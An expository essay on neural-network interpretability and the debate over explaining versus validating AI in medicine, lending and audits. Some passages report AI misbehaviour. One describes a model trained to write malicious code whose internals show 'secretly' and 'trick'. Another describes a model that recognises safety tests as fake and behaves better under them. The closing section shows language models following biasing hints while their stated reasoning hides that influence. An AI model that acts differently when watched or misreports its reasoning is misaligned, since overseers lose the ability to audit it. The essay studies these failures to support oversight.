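Here λ sets how heavily training penalises active features. Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a car, so the layer's values are (0.5, 0.87). Strengths of 1 for cat and 1 for car rebuild these values exactly, but so do strengths of 2 for cat, 2 for car and 1 for snow. The penalty is smaller for the first set, which correctly leaves out snow.

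Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They label each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it, and the labels can be misleading. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the method relies on the assumptions that features add up in a simple way and that few are active at once. They also note that checking what a feature does still requires resource-intensive causal tests.

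They also recall a problem with an older method, the probe, a small model trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. In badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random values than from those of a trained network. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. The features these extracted from transformers with random weights looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers.

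A sensible label may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. Interventions are the best reply to this objection. If suppressing a feature changes the network's output as the label predicts, the network uses that feature.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In one example, they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or first identified the state and then its capital.

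To find out, the researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks. It has 30 million features, of which few are active at once, and it approximately reproduces what the original blocks compute.
2. They ran the prompt through this replacement. They copied the attention weights from the original model and added error terms wherever the replacement's values differed from the original's.
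3. They calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones and to the answer, and removed those that mattered little.
4. They grouped related features by hand and gave the groups labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside these two steps.

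This graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if its answer depended on an intermediate step for the state.

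The tests support this circuit well, but the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. In another example, about whether the model recognises a person's name, they had to change the features far beyond their normal values to get a clear effect, which they took as a sign that they had found only part of the circuit.

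### Networks trained with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits found by using a replacement may partly reflect the simplifications researchers chose. At OpenAI, they instead trained new transformers whose circuits would be easier to find. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

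The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks. One was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

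The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The models still performed their tasks when the researchers fixed everything outside the circuits at its average value, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuits. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

The researchers used another circuit to predict a failure. Some Python lists contain other lists and need two closing brackets instead of one. To detect this nesting, the model averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among forty give only 0.05, which the next step can process as if the list were not nested. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers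 of similar ability made the same mistake. A heatmap of the brackets would not have revealed this weakness, which depends on how the network combines them.

These models take far more computation to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. The researchers needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied by hand, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence from circuits to single weights, finding that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

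A hospital or bank would want to understand the model it already has. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values, so that researchers can study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one. They call the results preliminary. Researchers using bridges must again check that the readable model works like the one in use.

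### Words inside the model

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a cheaper route. They looked for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it never does. Their method, the Jacobian lens, converts a vector from the middle of the network into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the calculation is

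token scores = W × J × h

The vector h comes from the layer under study. J describes how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, at the same position or later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. W is the model's table for converting final vectors into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list of words.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Across successive layers, the lens showed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output.

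Interventions suggest that the model uses these values. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to name soccer as the sport it had chosen, the researchers replaced the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". They also split the vectors for many concepts into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

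So a small part of what the model represents has a large effect on what it reports. But the lens can't directly read concepts that take more than one token to name, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. The part it can read never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in a layer. The model can write fluently with that part suppressed, which means much of its ordinary processing happens in parts the lens can't read.

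Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an assessment by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He expects the lens to help suggest explanations of odd behaviour, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

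### What circuits offer in critical tasks

Lindsey and colleagues also tried circuit tracing on medical questions. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active, driven mainly by the pregnancy and to a lesser extent by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the other diagnosis whose features had been active, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

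This is a textbook case, and the researchers warn against relying on the model's medical answers without an expert. In another of their cases, a man had fatigue and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, a good way to distinguish two possible heart conditions. The graph did not show whether the model had compared the two conditions or arrived at the question some other way.

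Circuits like these are more useful to specialists who audit a model than to the people it affects. Someone refused a loan needs to know what would have changed the decision. A diagram of features and weights would help them little more than the complex formula that the EU's Court of Justice rejected as an explanation.

An auditor may suspect that an X-ray classifier uses the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, as Zech and colleagues' network seemed to. She could look for the network's internal feature for the hospital, suppress it and measure how the pneumonia predictions change. The test would work only if the network represented the hospital in a form she could isolate.

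Auditors of language models can already try something similar. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on two models that had been trained to misbehave. It showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. These were relatively easy tests of the lens, since the researchers knew that something was wrong. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial. Suppressing these concepts sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the tests had otherwise missed, so an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have judged it safer than it was.

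### Partial coverage and narrower goals

An auditor can learn a lot from a circuit that reveals a fault, even if she understands little else about the network, but she learns much less if she finds no fault. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would very likely miss important problems, so finding none should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) likewise concludes that explanation methods are still far from accounting for everything such models do.

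Critics doubt that more work will close the gap. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published a commentary titled *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Lillicrap and Kording had already argued that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to grasp. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. In the same paper, published two months before the commentary, they called their method a stepping stone and compared it to the microscope, which let scientists see cells for the first time despite its limits. We don't yet know whether networks will prove as tractable as cells. The quotation-mark circuit shows that one behaviour can be explained completely, but the network was small and designed to make this easy.

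In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards narrower goals on which it could measure progress. Earlier that year, the team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. A probe doesn't explain how the network works, but an auditor who only wants to catch harmful requests may not need that explanation.

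## The view that tested reliability matters more than explanation

Some philosophers and doctors think people can responsibly use a black box without understanding its computation, even in critical tasks, if thorough tests show that it works.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus on whether clinical AI must be explainable nor a trend towards one. They name Floridi as a leading figure on one side and the philosopher Alex London on the other. Floridi wants to add explainability to the four established principles of biomedical ethics, which are autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice, while London puts accuracy first.

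### Treatments that nobody could explain

London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanisms were unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors accepted both drugs on good evidence that patients improved.

Convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful tests of results deserve more trust than theories that explain them. If a hospital chooses a readable classifier over a more accurate one, some patients will have a diagnosis missed as a result.

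London would restrict each system to the decisions for which tests have confirmed its accuracy. Nobody had tested the asthma rule as a way to decide whom to send home, so it is less of a counterexample than it appears. But the restriction would have protected the asthmatics only if someone had noticed that predicting deaths under the usual care was different from deciding whom to send home, and in that project people noticed because they could read the rule.

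### Pursuing the aims directly

Maya Krishnan argues in a 2020 paper, which Pedeferri summarises in *Against Interpretability* (2021), that people can often achieve the aims behind interpretability by other means. Without examining how a model works internally, a lender worried about discrimination can compare its error rates for men and women, and a hospital worried about shortcuts can test a classifier on another hospital's X-rays. This works for any aim that someone can state precisely enough to test, but Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations for the aims that nobody can state that precisely.

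Philosophers call a general version of this position computational reliabilism. Under Durán and Jongsma's definition, quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), researchers may believe an AI system's results if the system is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), the evidence for reliability includes formal methods, performance measures and the competence of the experts involved, all of which lie outside the algorithm.

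A doctor who disagrees with a network can't always decide what to do from its reliability alone. If the network is demonstrably better than she is, she should usually defer to it. If both are right 90% of the time, their records give her no reason to prefer either answer, and she would want to know what the network based its answer on. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that one side is rarely, if ever, clearly better than the other, and that clear superiority is hard to establish.

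### Explanations for one patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations can't support a decision about one patient, so people should rely mainly on validation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise their reasoning in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often can't judge whether the explanation of a single output is sensible, so she relies on intuition. If a heatmap marks a kidney, she doesn't know whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead.

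Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images, because a pixel has no meaning of its own. Each input in a patient's record is meaningful, so if an explanation singles out body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor may be able to tell whether the output is reasonable.

Meaningful inputs can still be misleading. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated hospital patients using causes they had chosen, so they knew what led to kidney disease. They trained a black box on 20,000 patients to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. Its AUC was 0.80 on 100,000 new patients. It was also well calibrated, meaning that among patients given a risk of 20%, for example, about 20% had the disease.

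The researchers then applied SHAP, a popular attribution method. It takes the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among her features.

| Input | Role in the simulation | Contribution to the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease | Smallest of the four |
| Age | Raises the risk | Greater age lowers the predicted risk |
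| Insulin prescription | No effect on kidney disease | Largest of the four, raising the predicted risk |

Smoking added little to the model's predictions because blood pressure already provided most of the same information. Insulin use helped because doctors prescribe insulin for diabetes, a real cause of kidney disease that the researchers had left out of the inputs.

The age effect arose because all the patients were in hospital. Suppose 20 of 1,000 younger people and 40 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and all 60 are in hospital. If 20 younger and 160 older people are there for other reasons, kidney disease affects half of the younger patients but only a fifth of the older ones. The model would correctly give older patients in this hospital a lower risk, even though age raises the risk in the population.

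A doctor who read the contributions as causes might reject a useful model, or advise a patient to stop taking insulin, which would probably make the patient worse. Carriero and colleagues say the problem also affects models that people can read directly, so replacing the black box with one of Rudin's models wouldn't solve it. They still think explanations can help with audits and suggest hypotheses.

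*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) makes the stronger claim that trust should rest on validation and on studies of how a model affects medical decisions, because explanations can confirm what doctors already believe or lead them to dismiss a sound model. The simulation shows that a sound model can have a misleading explanation, which supports part of this argument, but it doesn't measure how often such explanations mislead doctors.

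Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false dichotomy, because a hospital can have both. They also suggest that developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. In the kidney example, however, a developer who discarded the model because of its age effect would have rejected one that worked, so an implausible explanation is better treated as a reason to investigate.

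### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may decide on a hunch, then sincerely cite a missed payment as her reason. Zerilli and colleagues still want machines to explain their decisions in terms of reasons and aims, as people do, and think it is less useful to describe a system's internal architecture.

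Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute people's tendency to ask more of machines than of other people to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Even if this theory is correct, asking more of machines could still be justified.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* argues that the opacity of AI systems differs from that of human decision-making. Human decision-making is opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar across people, while AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly. Investigators know how prejudiced loan officers tend to discriminate, but a network might discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for.

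Hill gives a good reason to examine machines more closely than people, but the kind of explanations people give may not be the best way to do it. He warns that a system could produce plausible after-the-fact reasons that disguise how it really decided. Comparing refusal rates might reveal discrimination that those reasons conceal.

Some trust may be unavoidable. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for connections between what the explainer knows and what the listener knows. In this model, the search can fail even if the two communicate perfectly and have the same interests, and a more knowledgeable explainer may find it harder. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often explanations of real networks would fail for this reason.

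### What the sceptics would require instead

Developers would first state exactly what a system is for, such as detecting pneumonia in adults, and hospitals would treat any other use as untested. A good score on held-out data would not be enough, so developers would then test the system at hospitals that had supplied no training data and look for conditions in which it stops working.

They would also report results for each group of patients. In a hypothetical test, a classifier errs on 36 of 900 patients under 80 and on 20 of 100 patients aged 80 or over. Its overall error rate is 5.6%, but the rate is 4% for the younger group and 20% for the older one.

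The next step is a trial that compares patients whose doctors use the system with patients whose doctors don't. London wants such trials to measure outcomes that matter to patients. This partly answers critics, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, who say that accurate outputs don't guarantee better health because doctors may respond badly to them.

In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), the standard of reliability for high-stakes tasks includes handling uncertainty in a disciplined way. If a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, a hospital can send the doubtful X-rays to a radiologist. Once the classifier is in use, the hospital would keep checking its outputs against patients' later diagnoses, because scanners, treatments and patients change.

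### An invented choice between two models

Suppose a hospital has to choose between a black box and a readable model. The black box errs on 5% of familiar cases, which resemble its training data, and on 20% of unfamiliar ones. The readable model errs on 8% of familiar cases and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, their overall error rates are

black box: 5% × (1 − u) + 20% × u = 5% + 15% × u

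readable model: 8% × (1 − u) + 10% × u = 8% + 2% × u

The rates are equal when 13% × u = 3%, so u is 3/13, or about 23%. Above that share, the readable model makes fewer errors.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 in 13 (about 23%) | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

If 10% of the cases in the trial are unfamiliar, the black box will perform better. If a hospital chooses it on that basis and then buys a new type of scanner, 30% of its cases may be unfamiliar, and it will have chosen the worse model. As the sceptics say, the hospital can make the right choice without examining how either model works, but only if it knows what share of its cases will be unfamiliar.

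It could do better still by recognising unfamiliar cases as they arrive, then using the readable model for those and the black box for the rest. If 30% of cases were unfamiliar, this would lower the error rate to 6.5%. But such cases are hard to recognise. Cinà and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, which found that models' estimates of their own uncertainty don't reliably identify them in tabular medical data.

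The example also assumes that the readable model performs better on unfamiliar cases. A real one might not, so the hospital would have to test that too.

### How software differs from a drug

The comparison with drugs is weakest when a model moves to a new place. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but in a Thai hospital, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade.

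This failure supports testing at every new site more than it supports explaining outputs, because a heatmap would not have improved the lighting. Blackman and Veerapen similarly trace poor performance in new settings to the algorithm and its training data, which developers can describe openly even if nobody can explain the outputs. A doctor can then check whether the data included people like her patient. They add that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

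Testing also has limits, because a trial covers only the conditions someone thought to include. Cinà and colleagues note that clinical trials often recruit unrepresentative patients, take a long time and quickly become outdated. They also reject the idea that doctors are content with black boxes. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator needs to understand how the equipment can fail.

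A drug's formula stays the same after the trial, but developers update software. Suppose the first version of a classifier errs on 50 of 1,000 patients. An update corrects 35 of those errors and introduces 25 new ones, which reduces the total to 40. But a doctor who had learned when to doubt the old version won't expect the 25 new mistakes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls this kind of problem "update opacity". Developers could test every version, but if they release updates faster than they can run trials, the evidence will always come from an older version.

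In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote judges opacity by its practical effects. He considers it a problem if it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or prevents doctors from making good decisions with the model. By this standard, a hospital could accept a black box for a narrow task with stable equipment but refuse one for a task where patients and software keep changing.

### Reasons as well as good odds

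Suppose a lender's network classifies 95% of applicants correctly. An applicant it rejects can't tell from that figure whether she is among the other 5%, and she can't use it to find a mistake in her record. The law entitles some applicants to reasons, and there is a moral case for giving reasons to the rest.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) accepts that most people can't evaluate a model's reliability themselves. It argues that experts should produce evidence of reliability, and that everyone else has a right to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. But reliability alone doesn't justify a decision, which should also follow the community's rules. A court might predict rearrests more accurately by considering whether a defendant's brother has been in prison. Even if the prediction passed every accuracy test, the defendant could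 reasonably object to being judged on her brother's record, but only if she knew the court had used it.

Blackman and Veerapen find the case against black boxes compelling when the system makes the decision by itself, but much less so when a doctor treats its output as one piece of evidence among several. She can then give the patient her own reasons for a diagnosis. If the output changed her mind, though, she can cite the network's track record but can't explain what in this patient's data led to the output.

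## Whether explanations match what the network did

A lender may tell a refused applicant that a missed payment counted against her. She can check whether she missed the payment. In the lender's original linear model, the weights also show how much the missed payment affected the decision. But neither she nor the lender can read this from a deep network, so nobody has a true explanation to compare the stated one with. This makes it hard to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network did.

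Surveys that ask people to choose the best explanation measure plausibility, so they can't show whether an explanation matches what the network did. Stefanowski describes an online survey in which 148 people picked the best heatmaps for photographs of animals. Their choices often matched the features they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If a network had recognised tigers by the jungle behind them, a faithful heatmap would have marked the jungle, and these people would probably have rejected it.

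Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They change the input, the network or the training data, and check whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were faithful.

### Deletion tests

If an explanation has found the words that mattered, deleting them should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built two measures on this idea. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive, and the explanation highlights "wonderful" and "moving":

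| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A slow start, but a wonderful and moving film | 0.90 |
| A slow start, but a and film | 0.40 |
| wonderful moving | 0.85 |

comprehensiveness = full text − text without the highlighted words = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

sufficiency = full text − highlighted words alone = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A high comprehensiveness score means that the classifier depended on the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score, despite the name, means that those words were almost enough by themselves for its prediction. This explanation does well on both measures.

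But the classifier learned to judge only ordinary reviews, and "A slow start, but a and film" is unlike any of them. Its probability may have dropped because the text is garbled, not because the praise is missing. Images have the same problem, since few real photographs have grey squares over them.

DeYoung and colleagues also deleted words at random, which shows how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the text. These are their results for film reviews, averaged over deletions of the top 1% to 50% of words. Agreement with people, which has a maximum of 1, measures how well each method's scores pick out the words that human readers marked.

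| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods beat random scores, so garbled text can't explain the whole effect of deleting words. LIME did best on both deletion measures, although the words it chose resembled people's choices the least. Its lead is less impressive because LIME itself works by deleting words, so the test suits it.

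Removing pixels to test an explanation can produce images unlike those the network was trained on. To avoid this, Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the highest-scoring pixels from every image and retrained the network. For several popular methods, this reduced accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. But the retrained network is not the one whose output needed explaining, and it may have learned to use whatever pixels were left.

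Deletion can also miss a word that the network used. If a review calls a film "wonderful" twice, deleting either instance may hardly change the output, because the other is still there.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back. At each step they made a new heatmap of the same image and compared it with the original.

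When the network's weights were replaced with random values, heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but those from Guided Backprop stayed the same even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop calculates gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through each ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also failed this test.

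Integrated gradients heatmaps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several layers had lost their learned weights. But the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs, so a pixel that had counted for the class might now count against it. A viewer would miss this if the heatmap showed only the size of each score.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its label. Adebayo and colleagues observe that such heatmaps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any network. Both can seem convincing because people expect the evidence to lie along an object's outline.

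*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the randomisation test depend on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a heatmap has little else to mark, so the paper used images that contained both a digit and a shape. It trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps marked the right object for each network and looked different for an untrained network. Guided Backprop and plain gradients both passed this version of the test.

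Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer for images and reports that the heatmaps changed a lot when the weights did. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but a heatmap that marked exactly the pixels the network ignored would also change with the weights. The test can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful.

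### Finding a planted shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data to create a case where they know the true explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to sort X-rays by bone age. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other categories. They counted the network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these X-rays moved to the pre-puberty category. They also trained networks for which fewer than 10% moved.

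If a network relies on the tag, the ideal heatmap of a tagged X-ray marks only the tag. The researchers measured how closely real heatmaps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. They repeated the test on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

| Tagged images | Gradients, network relies on tag | Gradients, network ignores tag | Integrated gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated gradients, network ignores tag |
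|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network didn't. For the dogs, plain gradients marked the tag more strongly in the network that didn't rely on it. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore has a reason to investigate, but can't yet conclude that the network uses the tag as a shortcut.

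The tag is harder to find for an auditor who doesn't suspect it, because if she looks only at X-rays without one, no heatmap can show it to her. The researchers also planted a blurred background as a shortcut, and the heatmaps did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew what to look for.

TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a concept the user defines, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and a pattern of stripes, but only when the researchers tested for those specific concepts. It did not detect the blur.

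The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. Without a warning about shortcuts, people gave a faulty classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw no explanations and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds tested. Explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. After a warning, the median fell to 2 for people who saw TCAV results and stayed at 3 for those who saw heatmaps.

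*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. But even if explanations of sound and faulty networks differ measurably, a hospital usually has only one network and nothing to compare it with. It is safer to treat a heatmap as a suggestion and test it, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on their COVID-19 X-rays.

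### Heatmaps against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference. Three others drew their own outlines, which showed how closely experts agree.

The main measure was overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If a heatmap marks 100 pixels, the reference covers 80 and they share 30, the overlap is 30 / (100 + 80 − 30) = 0.2. A more lenient measure was whether the heatmap's hottest pixel fell inside the reference outline.

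Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists', revised to 24.0% in the version published in 2022. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. The gap tended to be larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For two findings, Grad-CAM matched the reference better than the other radiologists did.

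These results measure agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness, because the radiologists outlined the disease and not whatever the network used. The network recognised support devices such as tubes and wires very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the overlap between the heatmaps and the radiologists' outlines was only 0.163. The heatmap may have marked the wrong place, or the network may have needed only a short stretch of wire, in which case a faithful heatmap should differ from a radiologist's outline of the whole device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method caused the mismatch.

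Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use. That is a fair judgment of how well they show doctors where disease is, but it doesn't settle whether they show engineers which parts of an image the network used. A heatmap could agree perfectly with radiologists and still be wrong about what the network used.

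### The dispute over attention weights

The best-known argument about faithfulness in text models is over whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers with a single attention layer, an older design than the transformer. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The output also often hardly changed when they shuffled the weights or searched for very different ones. In one negative film review, moving attention away from the word "waste" did not change the result.

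This can happen because earlier layers have already mixed information between words. Suppose the vector for "waste" contributes −4 to the score and the vector for "time", which has absorbed much of the same information, contributes −3.8. With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is

0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × (−3.8) = −3.96

With the weights swapped, it is

0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × (−3.8) = −3.84

The two displays would highlight different words, but the classifier would give almost the same answer.

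Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, without changing the rest of the network. In a real classifier, the same parameters must produce the weights for every text. So they trained whole networks to copy the original's outputs while using attention as different as possible. This worked to some extent, but a simpler model that read each word separately did better with the original weights than with the altered weights or equal ones.

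The original attention weights had therefore captured information about which words matter for the task. But this doesn't show how the network reached a particular answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by the word. They also found datasets on which equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones, so attention could not have explained much there.

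DeYoung and colleagues found that attention agreed with people's highlights more closely than gradients or LIME did on five of their seven datasets, but its comprehensiveness was lower than that of gradients on all seven. On a fact-checking dataset, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the output's probability by 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words. Attention weights are therefore often plausible, but other methods are better at showing which words the classifier needed.

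### Reasons that language models write

Unlike a highlighted word, a written explanation can describe reasoning that had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers test for this by giving the model a bad reason to choose an answer and checking whether the explanation mentions that reason if the model used it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biases to multiple-choice prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts the correct answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed the bias, and in the worst case accuracy fell by 36 percentage points. Their chains of thought gave other reasons for the biased answer. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

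Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through problems at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether such models disclose what influenced their answers. They asked the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

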